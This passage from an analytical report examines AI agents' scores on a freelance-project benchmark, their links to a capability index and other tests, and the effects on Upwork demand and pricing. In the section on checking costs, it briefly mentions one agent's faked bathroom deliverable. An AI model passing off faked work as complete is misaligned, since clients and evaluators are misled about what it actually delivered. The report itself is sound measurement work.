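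Fable 5.1's score is the best evidence that the November setup did not help models far more than the mid-2026 setup did. Fable 5 completed 38 projects in mid-2026, and Fable 5.1 completed 43 in Anthropic's November table. If the new setup had doubled every model's success rate, Fable 5.1 should have completed about 76 even if it was no better than Fable 5. This comparison assumes that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 with the same setup, which the product page doesn't confirm. It also doesn't rule out that Anthropic added tools that only Fable 5.2 could use well.

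Anthropic left its safeguards on for the Claude scores. These safeguards usually send cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, so other models may have answered some of the requests. If so, they are more likely to have lowered the 41.3% than raised it.

Newer models may also make the distinction between model and setup less clear. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work" and can direct other agents to improve a result over several rounds. If so, the model itself does part of the work for which the Center for AI Safety needed a separate critic in mid-2026. Adding a critic might then help Fable 5.2 less than it helped earlier models, which would be the opposite of the "only together" case.

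### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Running every model in one scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Mazeika and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use performed poorly in Scale AI's desktop environment because Google had tuned it to work only in a browser, so they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. A low score for the computer-use version would have reflected this mismatch more than its ability to do freelance work.

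The 2025 tests weren't fully uniform either. On the advice of early users, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 extra instructions to check its work and a way to handle more than a million tokens of context. This makes sense for finding each model's best performance, but it makes the comparison with GPT-5 less even.

By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was running each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family. It argues that this is close to how people use the models for real work, and that it saves researchers from building their own scaffolds. But any difference between Claude Code and Codex then becomes part of the measured difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Opus 4.8's lead of five projects over GPT-5.5 could come from the scaffold, the model or chance. Companies also keep updating these products, so tests several months apart may use different versions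 of the same scaffold.

The best available scaffold is the better choice for estimating how much freelance work AI can do, since a client has no reason to use a worse one. The simplest way to also measure how much the models have improved is to rerun at least one older model whenever the setup changes. Opus 4.6 would be a good candidate. At the standard cap of $50 per project, running it on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000, plus the evaluators' time.

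## Is one model ahead, or is the whole field advancing?

The best RLI score rises whenever one model beats the old record, even if no other model improves. In November 2026 the record was 41.3%, but the other three models in Anthropic's table scored about 20%. The record alone is therefore a poor measure of AI agents in general.

### Measuring the field as well as the leader

The *frontier score* is the highest score any model has reached by a given date, and a *developer's best* is the highest for one company's models. The table also gives the median model score in each round of results, counting GPT-5.2 once, at its better setting.

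| | October 2025 | Before mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier score | 2.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| Anthropic's best | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI's best | 1.7% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| Butterfly Effect's best | 2.5% | 2.9% | No new score | No new score |
| Google's best | 0.8% | 1.3% | No new score | No new score |
| xAI's best | 2.1% | No new score | No new score | No new score |
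| Median of the round | 1.9% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 21.0% |

Between mid-2026 and November, the frontier score grew 2.6-fold, the median score 2.5-fold and OpenAI's best score 3.3-fold. OpenAI was therefore improving at least as fast as Anthropic, but from a lower starting point. The odds of success for Anthropic's best model were 1.3 times those for OpenAI's in October 2025, 2.8 times in mid-2026 and 2.7 times in November. Anthropic pulled ahead in the first half of 2026 and has kept roughly the same lead since.

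The median is useful because one exceptional model barely affects it. Without Fable 5.2, the frontier score in November would fall from 41.3% to 21.3%, but the median would fall only from 21.0% to 20.8%.

However, the median depends on which models get tested, and all the models tested since mid-2026 have come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The median of the five developers' latest scores is 2.9%, but this is also misleading. It is too low because three of those scores belong to old models. Neither median is a good estimate for the whole field in late 2026.

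### How long a second developer takes to catch up

The *catch-up delay* is the time between one developer reaching a score and another developer matching it. The table measures this delay between the models' release dates, most of which come from Epoch AI's model list.

| Score | First model to reach it | First rival developer's model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 4.9 months |
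| 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 2.5 months |
| 8.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, around September 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, around September 2026 | About 3 months |
| 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | None so far | Unknown |

The release date for GPT-6 Astra is an estimate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the model with Fable 5.1 but not with Opus 5.5, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra came out before Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September.

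The real delays may be shorter, because OpenAI released models in between that have no RLI score. If GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, could have matched Opus 4.8, the delay at 8.3% was only six weeks. The delays in the first two rows may instead be longer on equal terms, because GPT-5.5 ran in the improved setup of mid-2026 and the two Claude models it overtook did not.

Small differences can also distort this measure. No other developer has matched Opus 5.5's 21.3%, but GPT-6 Astra completed only one project fewer, so OpenAI has effectively caught up.

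### Why a record flatters its holder

Every score includes some luck, and the model with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Suppose four equally good agents would each complete 48 of the 240 projects on average, and their totals typically vary by about 4 from run to run. The highest of the four totals will be about 52 on average. If the researchers reran the agent that got it, they should expect it to complete 48.

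For *n* equally good agents whose scores vary by a standard deviation σ around an average μ, the expected record is

expected record = μ + *c*σ

where *c* is about 0.6 for two agents, 1.0 for four and 1.3 for six. The bias grows as more agents take the test. It also lasts, because a frontier score never falls, and a lucky result remains the record until another model beats it.

The bias is much smaller when the leader is far ahead, since it would have come first with or without luck. A standard way to correct for luck is to move the observed score part of the way back towards what you would have guessed beforehand:

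corrected score = observed − [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (observed − expected)

Here τ is how much you expect new models' true scores to vary. Suppose you had expected a new model in November to complete 60 projects, give or take 20. Fable 5.2 completed 99, and its total would probably vary by about 5 from run to run. The correction is then 25/425 × 39, or about 2 projects, which lowers the estimate of its true score to 97.

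The correction could have been much larger in October 2025. The differences between the six agents were no bigger than chance would produce, so τ could have been close to zero. If it was, the best guess for Manus was the group's average of about 4 projects rather than the 6 it completed. Later versions of Manus completed 6 and 7 projects, though, which suggests the first score wasn't all luck. If luck inflated that score, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% slightly understates the real improvement.

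### Fable 5's lead lasted a few months

Fable 5 was well ahead of every other model when Clark reported its score in July 2026. It completed 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5, the best result from another developer.

By November it was fairly clear that agents in general were improving, not just one Anthropic model. GPT-6 Astra completed 50 projects, Opus 5.5 completed 51 and Fable 5.1 completed 43.

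GPT-6 Astra's score is the most important of the three because OpenAI trained the model separately, whereas Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from the same company as Fable 5 and may share much of its training. Whatever allowed agents to complete 38 projects was therefore not unique to Anthropic. Fable 5.1 improved so little on Fable 5 that a more generous setup in November is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

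It's less clear whether the gain extended beyond those two companies, since no other developer has a score from the second half of 2026.

### Fable 5.2's rivals were older models

Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, about twice as many as any other model in Anthropic's table. The comparison favors Fable 5.2, because its nearest rivals, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were already on sale in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and Google has released its Gemini 4 models, but none of these has a published RLI score. As of early December, no other developer appears to have announced one.

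It is therefore too early to say whether Fable 5.2's lead will last longer than Fable 5's. Fable 5 stayed ahead of other developers' models for about three months, and Fable 5.2 had been out for less than one. Until someone tests the newer rivals on freelance projects, the best evidence is their results on other tests.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. The idea is that a model with more general ability should do better on most tests, even though each test also measures some specific skill.

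For each benchmark, the index uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's ability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 160 would score 50%, one at 170 would score 88% and one at 180 would score 98%. The first ten points of ability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, so a benchmark that models have nearly mastered is a poor way to compare the strongest ones.

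Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Not all models are tested on the same benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to put them on one scale. A benchmark is rated as difficult if only models that are strong on other benchmarks do well on it. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores matter. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score.

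The index has some weaknesses. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks and may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. A specialised model can also get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field.

ECI figures change a little as new results arrive, so it's safest to compare models using scores from the same date. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by late October Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.2 a record 174. They put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the probability that it was more capable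 than Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

The RLI puts these models in nearly the same order. Astra completed seven more projects than Fable 5.1 and one fewer than Opus 5.5.

### Does general ability explain the two leads?

If the RLI mostly measures general ability, a model's ECI should predict its RLI score. Eleven models have both an RLI score from July 2026 or earlier and an ECI in Epoch AI's list. Fitting the curve above to these models gives a steepness of 0.16, so a model with five more ECI points has about 2.2 times the odds of completing a project.

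In November, Fable 5.2 was five ECI points above GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying Astra's odds by 2.2 to adjust for that gap gives Fable 5.2 a predicted score of 37%, or 89 projects. It actually scored 41.3%, or 99 projects, a difference well within the estimate's uncertainty. Fable 5.2's lead in general ability therefore predicts most of its lead on the RLI.

The prediction is rough. The older models ran in weaker setups, which may make the curve look steeper than it is. Reading scores directly from the curve also works less well, since it predicts 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for Fable 5.2, both too high. ECI figures have drifted upward since the summer, which could explain some of the overestimate. If the index includes the RLI, some of the match is automatic, although one test among so many should have little influence.

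The index also makes Fable 5's lead in mid-2026 less surprising. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and had an ECI of 162.5, almost five points higher. But GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier, was less than one point behind Fable 5. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were within a point and a half of it. Fable 5 may have had no close competitor on the RLI mainly because nobody had published RLI scores for its closest rivals.

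The same reasoning suggests that other developers are doing better than their old RLI scores imply. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same ECI as Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% on the RLI, so Argon would score about 18%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had an ECI of about 157, the same as Opus 4.8, which would give it an RLI score of roughly 7%. These are guesses, and the one for Google could be too high, because Gemini 3 Pro completed only 3 projects, while the curve predicts about 8.

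### Do other tests of work show the same jumps?

Other tests of professional work partly confirm Fable 5's lead. In June, Mercor, a company that builds tests with professional experts, tested the model on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, law and consulting.

| Test, mid-2026 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 15.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
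| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| APEX-Agents | 45.0% | 42.5% | 38.4% |

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls Fable 5's software result the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive frontier models. Fable 5's odds of success were 2.3 times Opus 4.8's on APEX-SWE and a similar 2.1 times on the RLI. On APEX-Agents, the gap between the two models was within the margin of error, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both with 49.6%.

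So Fable 5 was far ahead at software and freelance projects but not at office work in finance and law. The way it works may explain part of this. Mercor found that Fable 5 searched code, read files and ran tests in parallel, and spent more effort checking its edits as it went. Poor checking was a major cause of failure on the RLI, so an agent that tests its own work should do better there too.

Other models had closed much of this gap by the autumn, but most of them were also Anthropic's. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Opus 5.5 leads APEX-SWE with 67.6%, and Anthropic's models take the top five places. Fable 5 is fifth with 58.8%, below its June score of 65.5%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Other APEX tests are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra is third in accounting, four points behind the leader, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 leads a test of short written tasks.

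GDPx, the very hard test of work in 11 fields that SemiAnalysis launched in early November, is a better check on Fable 5.2 because it includes that model's newest rival.

| | GDPx score | RLI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | No published score |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | No published score |

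The older models' scores come from Kan and colleagues' launch results, and those for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Fable 5.2 roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on both tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also doubled its predecessor's score on GDPx and finished slightly ahead of Fable 5.2. The gap between the two is about six of the 206 tasks, which could easily be chance.

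This is probably the best available evidence that November's gains went beyond one model. It also shows that more developers are near the front than two months of records might suggest, though Google's best model was still well behind. Kan and colleagues caution that safety filters lowered both leading models' overall scores because the test includes cybersecurity and biology.

### None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for its staff

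Epoch AI's trial on its own work is a more practical test of general ability. In the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart, the researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Reviewers marked the results against the same requirements they would apply to a person, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

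Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%, which is consistent with their similar RLI scores. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted the same work. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

The failure of all 11 tasks in October isn't surprising given the RLI scores. An agent with a 17.9% chance of passing each task, Fable 5.1's rate on the RLI, would fail all of them about 11% of the time.

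Hong's November round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the two models with the highest ECI fell short of the standard. If this round also had 11 tasks and Fable 5.2 failed all of them, its 41.3% on the RLI would poorly predict its performance on this kind of work. An agent with a 41.3% chance of passing each task would fail all 11 only 0.3% of the time. Epoch AI's stricter standard may explain part of the difference.

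The trial is better at showing what agents still can't do than at comparing them, because two models can both fail to meet a high standard even if one is much better than the other.

### What else could explain Fable 5.2's lead?

Fable 5.2's lead varies a lot between tests. The table compares its odds of success with those of Opus 5.5 on tests for which Anthropic's November table reports percentages for both models. It excludes tests that use special versions or settings and one that gives partial credit by rubric.

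| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling simulated robots) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 2.8 |
| RLI | 41.3% | 21.3% | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 2.1 |
| WANDR (searching for information) | 82.1% | 72.3% | 1.8 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 1.5 |
| AutomationBench (business processes) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 1.4 |
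| FrontierSWE (programming) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% | 67.7% | 1.4 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 1.2 |
| FrontierCode (programming) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Fable 5.2 did better on all ten tests, which supports the explanation that its general ability is higher, but its lead was largest in robot control and freelance projects. Some variation is expected, because the same gain in ability raises scores more on some tests than on others, and the RLI already looked like a test with large score gains in July. Still, the robot control result may reflect a more specific improvement.

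**Better vision or computer use** could raise both scores without doing much for programming, because guiding a robot arm and building a 3D model of a bathroom both require a sense of where objects are and how they fit together. The improvement would probably not be unique to Anthropic, because Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) credits both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with a sudden acceleration on robot-control tests. Tasks requiring precision had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, but the best system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

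Skill at operating a computer is a weaker explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1 and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, yet the two models completed almost the same number of RLI projects. Speed could also help on projects with a time limit. OpenAI found that Astra averaged about 40 minutes on tasks in an earlier version of OSWorld, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's RLI score doesn't stand out.

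**Higher spending.** Fable 5 had three times its rivals' budget in mid-2026, and Fable 5.2 may have had a similar advantage in November. But Fable 5's results elsewhere did not depend on using more tokens than its rivals. On APEX-Agents, it used slightly fewer than Opus 4.8 and about 37% fewer than GPT-5.5, according to Mercor.

Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on many tasks that resemble freelance projects, such as 3D design and animation, which it promotes as strengths of the model. Clients who need such work would benefit, but the RLI would be a worse guide to what the model can do elsewhere. It would be more worrying if a developer tuned a model so closely to a test that it did worse on new projects of the same kind.

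Mercor checks for this by writing new questions in the style of public benchmarks and comparing the scores. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original questions and 60.5% on Mercor's version, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% and 73.0%. Harder questions would lower both models' scores, so the difference between the drops is more informative than either drop alone. Opus 5.5's score fell about twice as far, though some of the difference may be chance, since Mercor wrote only about 100 new questions.

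Several of these causes could be at work together, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| General ability | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30% or more on the RLI in the same setup, and Fable 5.2's gains are spread over most kinds of project |
| Vision and spatial skill | Most of the gains are in 3D modelling, architecture and animation, and Fable 5.2's lead shrinks when agents cannot look at images of their work |
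| Higher spending | Opus 5.5 closes much of the gap when it gets the same budget as Fable 5.2 |
| Training aimed at freelance work | Fable 5.2 keeps its lead on new projects of the same kinds, but not in categories the RLI left out |
| Tuning to the RLI itself | Fable 5.2's lead shrinks on new projects of the same kinds |

Testing GPT-6.2 Astra would be the most useful first step. A score near 40% would make it very unlikely that only Anthropic has an advantage, but the cause could still be either general ability or a spatial skill that both companies had improved. A score near 20% would be much harder to reconcile with the general ability explanation, given how well the model did on GDPx. The results by category could then help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

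## What does the rate say about money and demand in the freelance market?

The automation rate weights every project equally, whether the professional charged $200 or $22,500. Clients and freelancers also care about the money, so Mazeika and colleagues added two measures in dollars.

### Dollars earned

*Dollars earned* is the total the professionals charged for the projects an agent completed. Nobody paid the agents these sums. If an agent could reliably do a $200 job for a few dollars, the price would probably soon fall far below $200.

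The table shows the figures that Mazeika and colleagues published for October 2025. The averages and percentages follow from their totals.

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 (2.5%) | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (2.1%) | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 (1.7%) | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
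| Grok 4 | 5 (2.1%) | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5, desktop | 2 (0.8%) | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 (1.3%) | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (0.8%) | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value, so the projects it completed averaged about half the overall mean price of $633. That is still above the median price of $200, because a few very expensive projects raise the mean. Six projects picked at random would also often average well below $633, since most samples that small would miss the expensive ones.

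Those few projects also make dollars earned a very noisy measure. The $22,500 project alone is worth 15.6% of the total, so an agent that completed it and nothing else would have an automation rate of 0.4% and look far better than Manus in dollars. An *effective sample size* shows how much precision the unequal prices cost:

effective sample size = (sum of prices)² / (sum of squared prices)

Even if all the other projects had the same price, the largest one would reduce the effective sample size to 36. For an agent that completes about 41% of the work, the margin of error would be roughly 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for the automation rate.

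The Center for AI Safety reported only automation rates in its mid-2026 update, as did Anthropic in November. If the 99 projects Claude Fable 5.2 completed successfully had averaged $633, the average price across the test, it would have earned about $63,000 on this measure. If they had averaged the same price as Manus's successful projects, it would have earned about $28,000.

### Autoflation

*Autoflation* is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the cheapest acceptable producer does each one. Mazeika and colleagues compare it to an index that tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods:

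autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

The lowest acceptable cost is the lower of the professional's price and the cost of running an agent that completed the project. A failed deliverable counts as infinitely expensive, so it can never be the lowest cost.

Here is an invented example with three projects and two agents.

| Project | Professional | Agent A | Agent B | Lowest acceptable cost |
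|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $4, accepted | $10, rejected | $4 |
| Video | $300 | $10, rejected | $20, accepted | $20 |
| 3D model | $600 | $16, rejected | $30, rejected | $600 |
| Total | $1,000 | $30 | $60 | $624 |

Autoflation is 1 − 624/1,000, or 37.6%. Each agent completed one project in three, but the measure combines their successes. Adding another agent can lower the lowest cost but not raise it, so autoflation never falls as agents are added, even if the new agent is worse than the old ones.

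Unlike dollars earned, autoflation also accounts for the agent's cost. An agent that spends $150 to complete a $200 project adds $200 to dollars earned but lowers the cost of the bundle by only $50. If the project were worth $100, spending $150 to complete it would not change autoflation.

Based on the dollar figures, autoflation in October 2025 was between about 1% and 5%, depending on how many of the agents' successes were on the same projects.

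The measure's main weakness is that it assumes the client already knows which agent will succeed. The $624 in the example excludes the $66 spent on the four failed attempts and the cost of finding out that they failed. Suppose the client runs both agents on all three projects and spends $15 checking each deliverable. The agents cost $90, the checks cost $90, and a professional still has to build the 3D model for $600. The total is $780, a saving of 22% rather than 37.6%.

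### When is it worth trying an agent first?

A client with a single job can either hire a freelancer straight away or try an agent and hire a freelancer if it fails. If the freelancer charges *H*, an attempt costs *A*, checking it costs *K* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then trying the agent first costs on average

*A* + *K* + (1 − *p*)*H*

This is less than *H* if *K* < *pH* − *A*, which means the money the client expects to save on the freelancer must exceed the combined cost of the attempt and the check.

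The table illustrates this with a $200 job. Actual spending per project is unknown for the 2026 models, so the table uses the mid-2026 spending caps, which are upper limits, as their attempt costs. Anthropic has published no cap or cost for Fable 5.2, so the table shows it at both caps.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Expected saving on the freelancer | Left over for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
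| Manus, at the 2025 average cost | 2.5% | $2.34 | $5.00 | $2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $16.60 | −$33.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $31.60 | −$118.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, lower cap | 41.3% | $50 | $82.60 | $32.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, higher cap | 41.3% | $150 | $82.60 | −$67.40 |

Trying Fable 5.2 first at $50 per attempt saves the client money if checking the work costs less than about $33. Trying Fable 5 first at $150 loses money even if checking is free. A higher completion rate doesn't necessarily make an agent a better buy, since Manus at about $2 comes closer to breaking even than Fable 5 at $150.

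For a client whose time is worth $60 an hour, $33 covers 33 minutes of checking. The RLI's evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's version. A client would have only the brief and might need a specialist to notice something like GPT-5.5's faked bathroom.

Mistakes in checking also cost money. Suppose the client wrongly accepts one in ten failed deliverables, and each time later has to hire the freelancer anyway and loses another $500 to delay or embarrassment. With Fable 5.2, this adds about $29 to the average cost (0.587 × 0.1 × $500) and leaves only about $3 for checking.

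However, clients can choose which jobs to try an agent on. An overall rate of 41.3% could come from an agent that completes 75% of one half of the projects and 7.6% of the other half. A client who knew which half a $200 job belonged to could spend up to $100 checking the agent's work if it was in the first half, and go straight to a freelancer if it was in the second.

At $150 per attempt and a 15.8% success rate, Fable 5 costs about $950 per successful project, so it would save money only on jobs priced above that, before counting the cost of checking its work. Agents do no worse on the RLI's longer projects, so the largest savings may be on large jobs. But small jobs seem to be the ones disappearing from Upwork.

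### Demand for workers in exposed categories

Siddiq and Zhang studied what happened to Upwork freelancers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They started with the 201,857 worker profiles visible in March 2026 and kept 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022. These workers had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

The researchers gave each worker's category an exposure score, based on the share of tasks that a language model could at least halve in time without lowering quality. Legal translation scored 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. They then used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares changes over time between groups:

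effect = change in exposed categories − change in unexposed categories

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Contracts per worker in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed categories. In the last four quarters of the data, from April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6%. For a worker with average exposure, the same estimates imply a fall of about 2% to 3%.

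In the categories most exposed to AI, demand also shifted towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang used workers' profiles, credentials, reputations and hourly rates to predict how many contracts each would get. In those categories, price became more important to the prediction and the other three became less important. One plausible reason is that clients expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, so they see less point in paying extra for an impressive history.

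The study leaves out people who joined Upwork after 2022, so newcomers may have taken some of the missing contracts. There may be many newcomers, since Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. The study also leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026, which would hide some of the worst losses.

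Studies that track job posts or demand for particular skills, instead of contracts per worker, have found larger declines. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, which found that posts for easily automated jobs fell 21% relative to posts for manual ones. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites another study that found demand fell 20% to 50% for skills such as writing and translation, but held steady or grew for work such as building chatbots.

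The exposure scores cover what a language model can speed up by itself, while the RLI's agents could also use sound and image generators. Siddiq and Zhang give audio and music production as an example of an unexposed category, but audio projects were among the first that agents completed on the RLI. If sound and image generators also reduced demand in the "unexposed" categories, the study understates AI's total effect.

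### Budgets for AI-related work

The OpenAI and Upwork study by Chin and colleagues, released on 10 November 2026, covers the part of the market that is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Most of the extra money appears to pay for extra hours, based on the numbers in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026).

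Fixed-price posts for AI-related work had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same subcategory and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts with recorded work, the AI-related ones took about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. If the fixed-price jobs also took 41% more hours, they would pay about 8% more per hour (1.52/1.41). This is only a rough estimate because the budget and hours figures come from different contracts.

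The 1.5% is far below the premium of more than 40% per hour that Upwork had reported for freelancers doing AI-related work. The two figures measure pay differently, but they probably differ mainly because Upwork's figure compares all AI work with all other work. AI work is more common in well-paid fields such as software, so much of the 40% may reflect programmers' higher pay.

The price and hours data run to April 2026 and show associations, not effects. Companies with big budgets may be more likely to ask for AI. Job posts also don't measure how much work clients have stopped outsourcing, because work they do with a chatbot instead is never posted.

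### What is happening to small contracts?

Upwork's management said on its first-quarter 2026 earnings call that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms. The article's examples are ordinary translations, posters, product descriptions and small website changes, which clients can now do themselves. More than half of the RLI's priced projects would fall in this range.

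Huxiu also reports counts by Vollna, a data company that examined more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 categories, including writing (down 32%), IT and networking (down 27%) and translation (down 20%). In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

These counts have no comparison group, so the effect of AI can't be separated from other causes. Translation is the most exposed category in Siddiq and Zhang's study, yet it fell less than IT and networking. A decline in nearly every category could also mean that fewer clients are coming to Upwork.

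Upwork's results for the third quarter of 2026 show that spending has shifted towards larger jobs. Clients spent $914 million through the company (Upwork, 2026). Spending per contract rose 9% to a record, and the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose 7%. Spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% to $112 million, or about 12% of the total.

The average contract value can rise just because small contracts have disappeared. Suppose clients sign 80 contracts for $200 and 20 for $3,000, an average of $760. If 20 of the small ones disappear, the average rises 18% to $900. Total spending falls only 5%, but the freelancers who relied on those 20 contracts lose all that income.

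A drop in small jobs on Upwork could have causes other than AI's ability to do the work. Upwork describes a "challenging demand environment" and has pursued larger clients. It also says that AI assistants are disrupting traditional search, which is one way clients find the site. AI could therefore reduce the number of small jobs on Upwork by changing where people look for help, even if it couldn't do any of those jobs.

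### Why demand can move against the completion rate

The freelance studies neither confirm nor refute the RLI's scores. When Siddiq and Zhang's data ended in March 2026, demand in exposed categories had been falling for three years, although the best RLI score of any model then available was 4.2%. Clients can stop hiring professionals even if AI's work is below professional quality, so the two findings are compatible.

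Suppose a professional poster is worth $250 to a café owner and costs $200, which leaves a benefit of $50. A rougher poster made with a chatbot is worth $120 and takes $30 worth of the owner's time, which leaves a benefit of $90, so the owner will make the rougher one. An RLI evaluator would fail it for being worse than the professional's, but the freelancer has still lost the job. The owner also does part of the work by guiding the chatbot and choosing the best result, whereas the RLI tests agents working alone.

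The kinds of work differ as well. The RLI excludes most writing work, which is one of the areas where demand fell most.

Demand for freelancers can also grow while agents complete a large share of the work. Suppose clients order 100 short videos a year, all from freelancers. Agents then become able to complete 60% of such jobs, and the lower cost leads clients to order 300. Freelancers would make the remaining 120, a rise of 20%. If clients ordered only 150, freelancers would make 60, a fall of 40%. The completion rate is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how much more clients order when prices fall, which no test of agents measures.

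AI agents can also add to the demand for freelancers. In August 2026, Upwork introduced a connection that lets AI tools draft job posts and search for freelancers, and it later announced a service for finding a person who can start immediately. Spending on work that began through the connection more than doubled from September to October, though Upwork gave no dollar figure and the total may still be tiny. An agent that fails at a floor plan could then create a job for an architect, but there might be fewer such jobs if agents improve.
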